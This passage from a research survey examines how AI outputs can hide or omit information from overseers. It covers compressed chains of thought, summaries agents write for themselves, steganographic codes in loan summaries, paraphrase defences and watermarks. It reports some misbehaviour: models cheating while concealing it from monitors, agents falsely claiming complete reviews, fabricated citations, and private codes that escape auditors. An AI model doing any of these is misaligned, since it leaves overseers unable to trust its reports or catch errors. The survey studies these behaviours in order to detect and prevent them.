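Here π is the probability that the model assigns. Suppose there are four chains, and an output has probability 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.275, so the bracketed term is log₂(0.8/0.275) ≈ 1.5 bits. If all four chains made the output equally probable, the term would be zero. The researchers concentrated training on the least informative chains by capping the reward for the most informative quarter.

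This reward could encourage a private code, because any distinctive mark in the chain would raise the reward if the model learned to produce a particular output after it. A second term therefore penalizes changes in which outputs the model produces after a given chain. The model can choose different chains, but it is penalized for giving an old chain a new meaning. This discourages new codes, though it would tend to preserve any code the model already had. Without this term, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond ended at 27.4 per cent instead of 46.6, and the average chain was 1,931 tokens long instead of 515.

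Starting from the most compressed model, the full method recovered 56 per cent of the lost monitorability on GPQA-Diamond and kept 80 per cent of the length savings. On MMLU-Pro it recovered 42 per cent and kept 82 per cent of the savings, and on AIME it recovered 24 per cent and kept 73 per cent. Accuracy rose a little on all three tests, reaching 64.2 per cent on AIME.

An example of what the repair restored comes from a physics question about how a hydrogen atom falls from one state to another through an intermediate level. The compressed chain mentioned the rule that allows three intermediate substates but considered only one. The repaired chain went through all three and gave each a probability of one third. The compressed chain was perfectly readable, so it had left out a step rather than written it in code.

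A chain could also score well by copying the answer, much like the explanations that revealed the label. When the researchers deleted copied answers from the chains, the monitorability scores hardly changed.

Part of the improvement may come from extra length alone. A control that rewarded the model for every extra token in the chain was competitive at repairing the compressed model, but it did much worse on a programming model that had learned to cheat and hide it from a monitor. With chains of about 235 tokens in both cases, the monitor caught 37.4 per cent of the remaining cheating after training with the information reward and 3.9 per cent after training with the length reward. Longer chains can restore steps that a model left out to save tokens, but they do little when a model has learned to conceal what it is doing.

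### Where illegible reasoning comes from

The chains in these compression experiments generally stayed readable. Some other reasoning models have produced text that people can barely follow, and researchers disagree about whether compression is the cause.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examined 14 models and reported that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their chains, then gave coherent answers. The text became less legible as questions got harder. Cutting the chain off where it became illegible reduced accuracy by 53 per cent, which suggested that the models were using the strange text. But this also removed any legible reasoning that followed, which may explain part of the loss.

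Length penalties are one possible explanation for strange chains of thought. *Some evidence against the idea strange CoT stems from…* describes this explanation before questioning it. On this account, chains grow during training, developers penalize the growth, and the model responds by fitting more into each token. Many strange chains do drop filler words, as the account predicts. The post proposes comparing the entropy of these chains with that of other language model text, since compressed text should be harder to predict.

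However, text that looks compressed may not save tokens. Tokenizers usually store common words whole, so removing the vowels from a short word can turn one token into two. Repeating an odd word several times uses tokens and adds almost no information. A model that writes this way could instead be imitating hurried notes in its training data, or its use of words could have drifted. A reward for correct answers gives the model no reason to keep using words as people do, as long as it can use them itself.

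A third explanation is that something went wrong when people ran the model. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated the R1 experiment using the same code but a different hosting company. The new chains were far more legible, with an average illegibility score of 2.3 compared with 4.3. None scored 7 or more, compared with 20 per cent of the originals. The model also got fewer questions wrong, 29 per cent instead of 40 per cent.

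If the strange text had been an efficient private language, removing it should not have improved the answers. On questions where the original chains had averaged 7 or more, the first host's answers were wrong 78 per cent of the time and the second host's 48 per cent. The original paper's author accepted that a faulty setup had probably contaminated the R1 results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, but pointed out that strange text can help a model somewhat even if clear text would help more. The rerun covered only R1, so it does not show what happened with QwQ or other models.

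The three explanations lead to different predictions. If compression is responsible, strange text should become more common as the length penalty increases, and should carry more information per token. Drift could occur even without a length penalty. If the fault lies in how people run the model, a correct setup should make the text clear without lowering accuracy. For R1, the rerun is strong evidence that the setup was at fault. For other models, the most useful evidence would come from comparing two training runs that differ only in whether they include a length penalty.

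Even a readable chain may leave out steps that a reader needs. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models partial chains from 12 reasoning models to see whether they could finish the tasks. Across 84,000 chains, those from the best-performing and the most efficient models helped least. This is a correlation across existing models and does not isolate the effect of a length penalty, but omitted steps would produce the same pattern even if the chains contained only ordinary words.

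### Penalties that wait for correct answers

Developers can reduce the pressure by delaying the length penalty until the model knows how to solve the problems. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You're Right*, found that a penalty from the start of training on logic puzzles made the responses collapse to very short texts, while accuracy became unstable or fell. Their alternative, Short-RL, gives each correct response a bonus of

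0.5, if length ≤ shortest + tolerance

0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest), otherwise

where "shortest" and "longest" refer to the correct responses to the same problem. Wrong responses get no bonus or penalty for length. The whole term switches off whenever accuracy drops too far below its best level so far, which in the logic experiment meant by more than 5 percentage points.

The tolerance lets a model explain more than it needs to without being penalized. In the logic experiment, the tolerance was 200 tokens, so a model that could solve the running-total problem in 20 tokens could also write out all 20 totals in full sentences, which takes about 160 tokens, and receive the same reward.

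On the logic puzzles, Short-RL cut the average response length during training from 1,477 to 889 tokens and the final length from 2,632 to 535. Accuracy was 93 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for training without a length term. In three mathematics experiments, Short-RL reduced the average length during training by 33, 11 and 21 per cent while largely preserving accuracy.

Penalizing length only when answers are correct is not enough by itself to preserve monitorability. Anwar and colleagues compressed gpt-oss-120b with a penalty that applied only when all eight answers were correct, and both monitorability and accuracy still fell. The penalty had no tolerance, so any response longer than the median lost reward, and the median fell during training. The two experiments also used different models and tasks, so it is hard to say how much the tolerance contributed. Yuan and colleagues judged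 their method by accuracy and length. A tolerance leaves room for steps that a monitor needs, but the reward does not encourage the model to include them.

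## Summaries written for an overseer or a later agent

Length penalties shorten the reasoning a model writes while solving a problem. A language model running as an agent, which reads files, calls tools and acts on the results, faces a stricter limit because the record of its work can outgrow its context, the text it can read at once. When that happens, the agent or another model writes a summary, the software clears the record, and the agent continues from the summary. A person overseeing the work may read the same summary or ask for a separate one.

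### Three ways to score a summary

Suppose an agent spends a day repairing a program and at one point disables a failing test instead of fixing the fault. The amount of detail a summary of that day must include depends on how developers score the summary.

Developers might train a model to write summaries by asking a person to rate how useful each one is. The rating depends only on what the person takes from the text, so hiding a code in the wording cannot raise it, and the objective never requires more information than an honest summary can carry. The model is more likely to omit or invent things. Someone who did not watch the work may give a high rating to a clear, confident summary that fails to mention a disabled test.

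Another option is to have a second model answer any question about the day from the summary alone. The writer does not know which question will come, so the summary has to cover all of them. If there are 2,000 possible yes-no questions, with unrelated and evenly balanced answers, perfect accuracy requires a summary carrying 2,000 bits, even if the second model is asked only one. By the formula used for the twenty roofs, 90 per cent accuracy requires about 1,060 bits.

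An agent that continues its own task usually needs much less information than an overseer does. Its summary only has to distinguish histories that call for different next steps, and can leave out anything the agent can find again by opening a file or rerunning a test. If the tests now pass, the agent may be able to finish without knowing that it disabled one, but the overseer needs to know. A short sentence would be enough, but the score doesn't reward the agent for writing it.

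### A budget for 400 tool calls

Imagine that the agent made 400 tool calls, each of which succeeded or failed on one of 50 files. If all 100 combinations are equally likely and the calls are independent, the record holds

400 × log₂(50 × 2) ≈ 2,658 bits

A 200-word summary has about 1,200 characters and, at one bit per character, carries roughly 1,200 bits, some of which are used for phrasing. A summary that let a reader recover every call would need at least 1,458 bits more than that. These would fit in the same length, about 270 tokens, because that many tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could hold about 4,500 bits if they could appear in any order.

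Real records are more predictable, because an agent tends to stay with one file for a while and most of its calls succeed. Suppose each call has a 90 per cent chance of concerning the same file as the one before, and a 95 per cent chance of success. The choice of file then takes about 1.03 bits per call and the outcome 0.29, which brings the whole record down to about 530 bits. Requiring the summary to report less of the record lowers that figure further.

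| What the summary must convey | Independent calls, half fail (bits) | Runs on one file, 5% fail (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Every call and its outcome | 2,658 | 530 |
| When each failure occurred, and on which file | 1,529 | up to 227 |
| Files whose last call failed | up to 50 | up to 50 |

Asking only for failures brings the summary within the 1,200-bit limit if failures are rare, but when half the calls fail, the list still exceeds the limit by more than 300 bits. Asking which files still have a problem at the end works in both cases. Ordinary sentences carry less information than the limit allows, so a summary that needs 530 bits may barely fit in practice, whereas one that needs 50 bits fits easily.

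### Summarizers that had to rebuild the source

A summary has to carry the most information when the objective is to reconstruct the whole original from it. Researchers used this objective in the 2010s to train summarizers with few or no human-written summaries. In *Language as a Latent Variable* (2016), Miao and Blunsom trained one network to shorten a sentence and another to rebuild the original from the short version. A pretrained language model steered the short versions towards plausible sentences.

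Wang and Lee (2018), in *Learning to Encode Text as Human-Readable Summaries using Generative Adversarial Networks*, borrowed CycleGAN's discriminator for the same purpose. Their generator turned the opening sentence of a news article into something like a headline, and a reconstructor rebuilt the sentence from it. The discriminator compared the output with real headlines, though not with the headline of that article. The generator's loss was

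α × reconstruction loss − discriminator's score

Wang and Lee expected that without the discriminator the output might be readable only by the reconstructor. When the weight α was too large, the text stopped resembling human writing, and when it was too small, some summaries were unrelated to their source.

Wang and Lee also found a hidden channel in an early version of their system. For each position in the summary, the generator gives a probability to every word in a vocabulary of 15,000 and then picks one. The early version passed the probabilities themselves to the reconstructor. The generator learned to store information about the source in them, which made it difficult to draw a meaningful sentence from the result. One chosen word can carry at most 13.9 bits, but 15,000 probabilities can carry far more, much as fractional concept scores did. Wang and Lee closed the channel by passing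 on only the chosen words.

*SEQ^3* (Baziotis, Androutsopoulos and colleagues, 2019) also restricted the reconstructor to actual words, and used a smooth approximation only to calculate the corrections during training. It returned to using a language model to keep the text readable. A topic loss compared the average meaning of the summary's words with that of the source's words, giving more weight to rare ones, and a length loss trained the summary to end at the intended length.

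The table gives results on English news sentences. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with the human headline, and ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of adjacent words.

| Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| First eight words of the source | 21.9 | 7.7 |
| Wang and Lee, best version without matched headlines | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| Baziotis and colleagues, full system | 25.4 | 8.2 |
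| Same system without the language model | 24.5 | 6.7 |
| Same system without the topic loss | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Wang and Lee's generator, trained on matched headlines | 33.2 | 14.2 |

Removing the language model lowered scores on word pairs most, as expected if its main contribution was word order. Training failed to converge without the topic loss, so reconstruction led this system to meaningful summaries only after another loss had guided it towards the right subject. The comparison between the two teams is uneven because Wang and Lee trained their discriminator on headlines from the same collection, while Baziotis and colleagues used none.

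A 31-word sentence about American sailors holds roughly 190 bits, at about six characters a word and one bit a character, while its 12-word summary holds at most about 70. The summary had to leave information out, which is why Baziotis and colleagues did not expect the reconstruction loss to reach zero. It reported that the sailors who foiled Somali pirates had flown home, but omitted that their captain was still aboard a navy destroyer.

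Their system also tended to copy the opening words of the source. They suggest that these words help the reconstructor most because it predicts one word after another, so early mistakes do the most damage. Copying is honest but may leave out the main point. Other summaries became ungrammatical towards the end. On another test set, the system did slightly worse than cutting each article off after 75 bytes.

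Wang and Lee had similar trouble with longer articles. Their generator picked out important words but sometimes failed to join them into sensible sentences, and its ROUGE-2 score was 9.4, compared with 17.7 for an article's first three sentences. Even in a short summary, one version dropped a crucial word, turning a report of a father and son with "suspected links" to al-Qaeda into a statement that they had links. The reconstructors may also have relied on a code in the choice of words, but measuring overlap with human headlines can't detect this, so the visible failures are better established.

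### Answers that have to help another AI

The Alignment Research Center's 2021 report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrates a weakness of human ratings with a diamond in a guarded vault. A reporter, meaning a model trained on those ratings to answer questions about the vault, can learn to predict what a person watching the cameras would believe. Whenever that person can tell what happened, its answers match those of an honest reporter and score just as well. But if a thief takes the diamond and makes the cameras show it still in place, the reporter says it is safe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl et al., 2026) proves that no feedback-based training that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect.

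Sixteen of the winning entries in the Alignment Research Center's later contest proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers are useful to another AI. *ELK prize results* explains why this might work. Rewarding varied answers fails because the reporter can make them up. But true answers seem to hold information in an especially simple and useful form, so a reward for usefulness might favour them. The other AI might use the answers to guess the predictor's internal state, forecast later observations or defend the vault's sensors. The idea is most plausible if that AI has limited computing power, since invented answers may depend on the predictor's state in a way that is very hard to reverse.

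As described at the start, the objection is that a reporter can hide information in its phrasing or in answers nobody can check. The Center adds that arbitrary answers can carry more information than true ones, unless the true answers are as unpredictable as possible. For example, if there are 100 yes-no questions that the overseer cannot check, and the true answer is "no" 95 per cent of the time, the true answers carry about 29 bits in total, while arbitrary answers can carry 100. A reward for usefulness could therefore favour the false answers by about 71 bits.

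Even if an overseer strips out the phrasing and checks that the answers are consistent, answers about some facts could still carry a code. The Center's simplest example is a fact unconnected to anything else, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. An overseer can avoid asking irrelevant questions like that. But when someone may have tampered with the cameras, the footage doesn't show whether they did, so a reporter able to compute such a code could use its answer to that question as part of the code.

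### One loan summary, two readers

The steganographic gap, described at the start, compares how useful a text is to a Receiver who knows the code and to a Sentinel who does not. Anwar and colleagues also define a version without units:

normalized gap = 1 − I(Sentinel) / I(Receiver)

A value of 0.9 means that 90 per cent of the benefit to the Receiver is unavailable to the Sentinel. The result applies only to the task used for the comparison. In one test, the same reasoning texts showed almost no gap when readers had to predict an answer, but a large gap when they had to spot remarks about being tested.

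The researchers applied the measure to financial summaries. A model read a loan application, wrote a summary and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. They had built the data so that the "correct" decision depended on the applicant's nationality, and they penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The applicant's income and expenses gave the correct decision only 70 per cent of the time.

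If both decisions are equally common, the permitted facts fall about 0.41 bits short of what 90 per cent accuracy requires, as in the film review with nine remarks. The summary's length is not the cause, since a few words could easily supply the missing information. The shortfall arises because the penalty bans one fact.

The researchers also rewarded the model for a favourable tone towards one nationality and an unfavourable tone towards the other. After training, its decisions were about 90 per cent accurate. However, any reader could pick up the tone. The untrained base model, acting as Sentinel, reached 88 per cent accuracy from the summaries, the same as the trained model in that test. The normalized gap was −1 because the summary raised the Sentinel's accuracy by about 22 points and the Receiver's by 11. Since their final scores were equal, the gap reflects only the Sentinel's lower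 starting accuracy. Neither model could tell the applicant's nationality from the summary.

By this definition, the summary contained no hidden code, but an overseer might still object to it because it conveyed a biased decision without giving the reason. Anwar and colleagues report that training went further in the original loan experiment, run by Farquhar and colleagues (2025). The model there first used an openly readable signal like this one. After many more training steps, it switched to a private code, which an untrained auditor could not use as well. A short training run may therefore end before such a code develops.

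### What paraphrasing removes and what it damages

A paraphrase should remove a code that depends on wording and preserve the meaning. Anwar and colleagues tested this on loan summaries in which they had planted six codes, two each in the formatting, the wording and the meaning. Models trained to read the codes always made the correct decision from the original summaries. The researchers instructed the paraphraser to keep every detail in one prompt, and in a more aggressive one to also disrupt formatting, vocabulary and sentence structure while preserving the content.

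The table shows how often the trained models were still right afterwards, where guessing would score 50 per cent. It also shows how many of 100 paraphrases per code kept the original content, as judged by a model.

| Where the code lay | Right after mild paraphrase (%) | Right after aggressive paraphrase (%) | Content kept, mild (%) | Content kept, aggressive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, code 1 | 100 | 61 | 98 | 88 |
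| Formatting, code 2 | 96 | 74 | 96 | 88 |
| Wording, code 1 | 84 | 38 | 95 | 76 |
| Wording, code 2 | 50 | 52 | 100 | 84 |
| Meaning, code 1 | 100 | 95 | 97 | 81 |
| Meaning, code 2 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 86 |

The mild paraphrase fully removed only one code. The aggressive one weakened all four codes carried by formatting and wording but barely weakened those carried by meaning. This is unavoidable, because a faithful paraphrase preserves the meaning and therefore any code carried by it.

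The aggressive paraphrase also damaged 16 per cent of the summaries overall. It replaced $11,457 with "more than $11,000" and 12 years with "a decade and a half". In another summary, it changed $18,742 in annual expenses to $18,742 in monthly expenses, a twelvefold error.

To see whether such changes mattered, the researchers paraphrased 2,000 summaries that contained no code and gave them to a separate model. Its overall accuracy fell only from 69 to 66 per cent. It recognized 74 per cent of the loans it should accept, up from 71, but 59 per cent of those it should reject, down from 67. Vague wording in the paraphrases had left out some of the high expenses and other bad news that justify a rejection. So a drop in performance after paraphrasing may come from a lost code or from lost facts, and unchanged performance does not rule out a code.

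The steganographic gap detected all six codes, with the Receiver ahead of the Sentinel by 27 to 52 percentage points, but it also gave some false readings. For one formatting code, the Sentinel scored only 48 per cent, compared with 68 per cent on ordinary summaries, because it was unused to the style of the coded summaries and accepted nearly everyone. Asking it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding raised its score to 65 per cent, so much of the apparent gap had come from unfamiliarity. The same step did not help with one of the codes that used meaning rather than formatting. Those summaries included false statements that the Receiver had learned to ignore but that misled the Sentinel, which also lacked the code.

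### Agents that summarize their own work

In the loan experiments, researchers planted or encouraged the signals. Developers now train agents to write summaries for their own later use, and these agents could in principle develop codes without that encouragement. In *CompactionRL* (2026), an agent nearing its context limit writes a summary and restarts with that summary and a short stretch of its most recent activity. A reward for completing the task correctly trains both the summaries and the ordinary actions. On a set of software repairs, changing only the model that wrote the summaries made a large difference to the agent's success.

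SUPO works similarly. *ContextPilot* (2026) describes a version in which the agent writes a summary at 28,500 tokens and learns to summarize while learning to use tools. In both methods the agent later reads its own summary, so it has a co-trained decoder. The final reward does not depend on whether a person can follow the summary.

The task determines whether a summary needs to carry more information than it honestly can. By the estimates used for natural language autoencoders, 25,000 tokens of English hold about 100,000 bits and a 2,000-token summary holds about 8,000. The whole record could not be recovered from such a summary, but an agent seldom needs all of it to continue the task. An agent repairing software can also reopen its files, while one that has spent hours reading web pages may depend more on its notes.

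*FoldAct* (2025) rewards summaries for keeping information that leads to success on the task, and adds a penalty when the agent would act differently with the summary than with its full history. To avoid the penalty, the summary has to carry whatever in the history would change the agent's choices, including habits and false starts that don't affect the result. Because the penalty depends only on the agent's actions, a summary in a private code could satisfy it as well as one in plain English.

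In other designs, the model that writes the summary is separate from the agent that reads it. In the training-free version of ReSum that *ContextPilot* used as a comparison, an external model writes the summaries. *ARC* (2026, unrelated to the Alignment Research Center) trains a context manager to produce an updated memory and checklist by imitating examples. The manager learns separately from the agent's actions and gets no feedback from the task, so it isn't rewarded for inventing a code the agent can read. It also gets no signal when its examples leave out something the agent later needs.

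*SUMONE* (2026) also returns to reconstruction. It trains a summarizer on raw agent records by masked reconstruction, in which a model has to fill in hidden parts. If the summarizer cannot know which parts will be hidden, this resembles having to answer any question. Training does not involve any particular agent, so the agents that later use the summaries are decoders that were not trained with the summarizer. On web research and software repair, the summaries cut the cost of a task by 70 per cent while performance dropped by 0.04. Those agents could not have used a code that only a co-trained decoder could read, which suggests that the useful information was mostly stated openly.

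Apparently no one has published a test of whether summaries that agents learn to write for themselves contain unreadable or hidden content. High task scores can't rule it out, because a code would raise them too. Researchers could use the steganographic gap to test for such content by saving a summary and giving it both to the trained agent and to a comparable model that has never trained on such summaries, each in its own copy of the same environment. If the second model did much worse, researchers would need to let it restate the summary in its own style before concluding that the text held a code. The test would also have to run long enough for the information to affect the agent's actions, which could be long after it wrote the summary if the task lasts days.

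## Audit trails: citations, stated reasons and watermarks

People who oversee an AI system often want its work to be traceable, which may mean any of three things. A record shows what the system did, such as which files an agent opened. An attribution ties a claim or decision to whatever produced it, such as a document or a low score for income. A mark lets someone prove later that a text or image came from a particular system. Each requires a different amount of information, and not all of it has to fit in the model's output.

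### Logs that grow with the work

If the agent with the 200-word summary had made 4,000 tool calls instead of 400, its history could have grown from 2,658 bits to about 26,600, but the summary would still have held about 1,200. A log file avoids this problem if software adds a line at every tool call, because the file grows with the work. Such a log is a declared side channel. The model does not write it, so the model could put a code in it only through its choice of calls.

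Auditors can also check what a model writes about itself against a log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares the plan an agent wrote beforehand, the report it wrote afterwards and the log of its tool calls, after translating all three into the same six types of action.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) compared agents' reports with their logs for 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. Each agent had to review a set of files, such as the code of a billing service, and report the review's scope. The files always fitted into the model's context, and a file counted as covered if a single line unique to it had appeared there. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 per cent of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete,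 and in another 27.5 per cent it did not disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

Disclosing the gap takes one sentence, so lack of room cannot explain these reports.

### What one citation can carry

A log can show that a document entered the model's context, but not whether it affected the answer. Citations are meant to show which documents did. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model, which cites the passages its sentences came from.

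If the software supplies five passages, a citation to one of them can carry log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. A sentence may depend on several passages and also on what the model learned in training. Each of these six sources either mattered or did not, which gives 64 combinations, or up to 6 bits. A format with exactly one citation per sentence can therefore fall 3.7 bits short, and it cannot show that a claim came from training. Allowing several citations and a "from memory" label removes this shortfall, though recording how much each source mattered would take more bits.

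*ProvenAI* (2026) gives an example of an answer that drew on many sources. A system given ten documents correctly answered that Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and cited the document on each man. When the researchers removed one document at a time, removing any of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the citations, while removing one of the two cited documents had little effect. This is a single case, and the seven may not all have supplied information, because small changes to a prompt can alter an output for trivial reasons.

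### Citations attached after the answer

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to make it. A model may answer from memory and then attach a document that agrees, which the paper calls post-rationalization. Anyone who looks up the document will find support for the statement in either case.

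To test for this, they took a short phrase from an answer by the model Command R+, added it to a document that the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 57 per cent of cases where that document was relevant but previously uncited.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. When the researchers added four words from the model's sentence to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available.

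They also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. The table shows how often a sentence's citation moved to the altered passage when the first answer had not cited that passage.

| Question set | Original model (%) | Search-R1 (%) | ReSearch (%) | R-Search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
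| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The only statistically significant change was that R-Search did 3 points worse on RAGTruth. The study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, so it may have missed smaller improvements. A large improvement would have been surprising, because the agents' rewards did not depend on which passage they cited.

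Khan and Bhuyan added a control without the planted words. When the answer already cited the altered passage for another sentence, the model cited it somewhere in 79 to 90 per cent of the new answers. Without the planted words, it did so in 100 per cent, because the researchers had picked passages that the answer cited. Wallat and colleagues had reported 55 per cent for such passages without a control, so that figure shows little. The control does not explain the drop from 57 to 14 per cent on uncited passages, where the baseline is zero by construction. The two studies used different models and prompts, and Wallat and colleagues counted only answers that repeated the phrase.

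A moved citation can also have an innocent explanation, as Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge. They instructed the model to answer only from the passages and to end each sentence with exactly one citation. After the change, the cartoon summary did contain the words, and the required format did not allow the model to cite both passages.

### Changing the fact instead of the passage

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) used a more direct test. It replaced a number, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that answers with the new number has used the passages, while one that answers with the original has relied on memory.

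The share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2 per cent for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 15.7 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 per cent of these answers still carried a citation, about the same as for answers taken from the passages. The rates depend on how implausible the false date is. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6 per cent of the time when the date was moved by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3 per cent of the time when it was moved by 120 to 200 years. In about a quarter of all cases, the largest Qwen model gave a more informative answer, which reported the date in the passage, gave the one it remembered and objected to the source, a conflict that a bracketed number cannot express.

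Abbas and colleagues also tried a standard check, in which another model judges whether the cited passages support the claim. It did no better than chance at identifying answers given from memory. They conclude that support checks are structurally unable to detect the problem, because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That is right in ordinary use, since agreement doesn't show where a claim came from. But in this experiment the cited passages contained a different date from the answer. The checker should have flagged the contradiction and did not, so the result is also evidence that the checker was weak.

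The paper's best detector compared the model's probabilities at the disputed word with and without the passages, but even this comparison mostly measured what the model already knew. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original values without any passages, yet when given the altered passages, it followed them in 191 of those cases.

Sometimes no suitable source exists, and a model can meet a demand for a citation only by inventing one. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to open models, a third of them built so that no correct citation was possible and an honest model would have to decline. Across all the questions, the fabrication rate was 4.8 per cent in base models and 56.7 per cent in models trained further to follow instructions or suit people's preferences. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the further-trained models but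 not in the base models. Naboulsi had predicted that the increase would be concentrated where invention was most tempting, but it was not, and plain instruction-following could also explain the results. Naboulsi's answer to the title's question is "possibly, but not proven".

### Asking a model what it relied on

A model can state whether a particular piece of information affected its answer, which takes one bit, instead of citing a passage. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) added a user's suggested answer to each question. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave the same answer at most once in four attempts without the suggestion.

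Nine of eleven frontier models credited a suggestion that had influenced their answer in only 1 to 31 per cent of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71 per cent, but it also credited 65 per cent of the suggestions that had made no difference. Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models on their own answers, replacing only the final line with a true statement of what the answer had relied on. Balanced accuracy (0.5 for guessing) rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. A model trained to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning scored 0.74 in its reasoning but only 0.50 in its final answer. The final line could already have carried the information, but the models needed training on that line to include it.

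Such statements are not always made up. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) reports that replacing the document after a model had answered did not change the source the model then named, but inserting internal state stored during a different run did. The stated source therefore depends on something formed while the model was answering, but it can still be wrong. Free-form reasoning can still leave out an influence. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), removing one news article moved a forecast by more than 5 percentage points in 460 cases, and in 107 of those the written reasoning showed no change beyond ordinary variation.

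### Reasons and records required by law

US credit law limits how much a stated reason has to convey. A lender that refuses an application must give the principal reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB), sets no fixed number but says that more than four are "not likely to be helpful". The lender may write "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. Identifying up to four of 40 factors takes at most 17 bits, which easily fits in a short letter.

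Even with the limit, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The commentary suggests finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for applicants who barely passed or for all applicants. These two comparisons can produce different lists, so an accurate reason may still depend on the method. But once the lender fixes the method, the scores determine the list, which leaves little freedom to hide a code in it.

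In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on denials by complex algorithms (*Withdrawn Guidance*), but the duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the regulation. Amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 changed three other parts of the regulation, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

The EU's AI Act has separate requirements for logs and explanations. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The log can grow for as long as the system runs. The explanation has to be short enough to be useful to one person, and neither article requires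 it to contain enough information to reconstruct the whole history.

An amendment postponed many of these duties. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains that the obligations for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and hiring, now start on 2 December 2027. Article 12 applies to those uses from that date. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which originally applied from 2 August 2026, so the postponement may not extend to it.

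### Watermarks as authorised hidden channels

A text watermark is a hidden channel that a developer adds on purpose, and only someone with the right key can detect it. It follows a rule that the developer chose, unlike the code in CycleGAN's maps, and it usually conveys only that a particular system wrote the text.

*Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026) describes a common token-level method, known as KGW:

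1. A secret key divides the model's vocabulary into "green" tokens and the rest.
2. As the model writes, the software raises the scores of green tokens by a fixed amount, so the model chooses them more often.
3. The detector uses the key to count the green tokens, H, in a text of n tokens, and compares the count with what chance would give:

z = (H − γn) / √(γ(1 − γ)n)

Here γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. If γ is one half and a text of 200 tokens contains 130 green ones, z is 4.2, which fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would reach. Detection needs enough text, because a text of 20 tokens with the same share of green ones, 13, has a z of only 1.3, and about 13 per cent of unmarked texts of that length would have at least as many.

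It also needs freedom of word choice. In software code, the model is often nearly certain of the next token. As *CATMark* (2025) explains, a small bias then has no effect, while a large one can break the program. *TextSeal* (2026) gives a formula for a watermark of a different design. For a text of T tokens, the average detection score is T without a mark and, with one, at least

T + (π²/6 − 1) × H

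where H is now the entropy of the text in nats, units of 1.44 bits. For 100 tokens, the unmarked score averages 100 and typically varies by 10. With 100 nats of entropy, the mark adds at least 64 points, which is easy to detect. With 5 nats, the guaranteed addition is only 3.

Token-by-token methods may underestimate how much room a text has for a watermark. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) argues that a tightly constrained text may still have many acceptable versions, even if each token seems almost fixed once the model has begun. A method that chooses among whole versions could use that freedom, but it would not work where only one version is acceptable.

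### A text that cannot carry a mark

Suppose a customer asks a model to repeat the order number 4481-7302-9956. Only one answer is correct, so the text has zero entropy. The watermarked and unwatermarked versions are the same string, so no detector can tell them apart.

Suppose the model writes a short function in which everything is fixed except one variable name, with four equally likely options. A key could select one of the four as the mark, which uses all 2 bits of freedom. But the detector would wrongly flag a quarter of unmarked functions, because programmers who had never used the model would sometimes choose the same name. To limit false alarms to about one in a million, the function would need ten such free choices, or 20 bits, however long it was.

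### What the marking rules require

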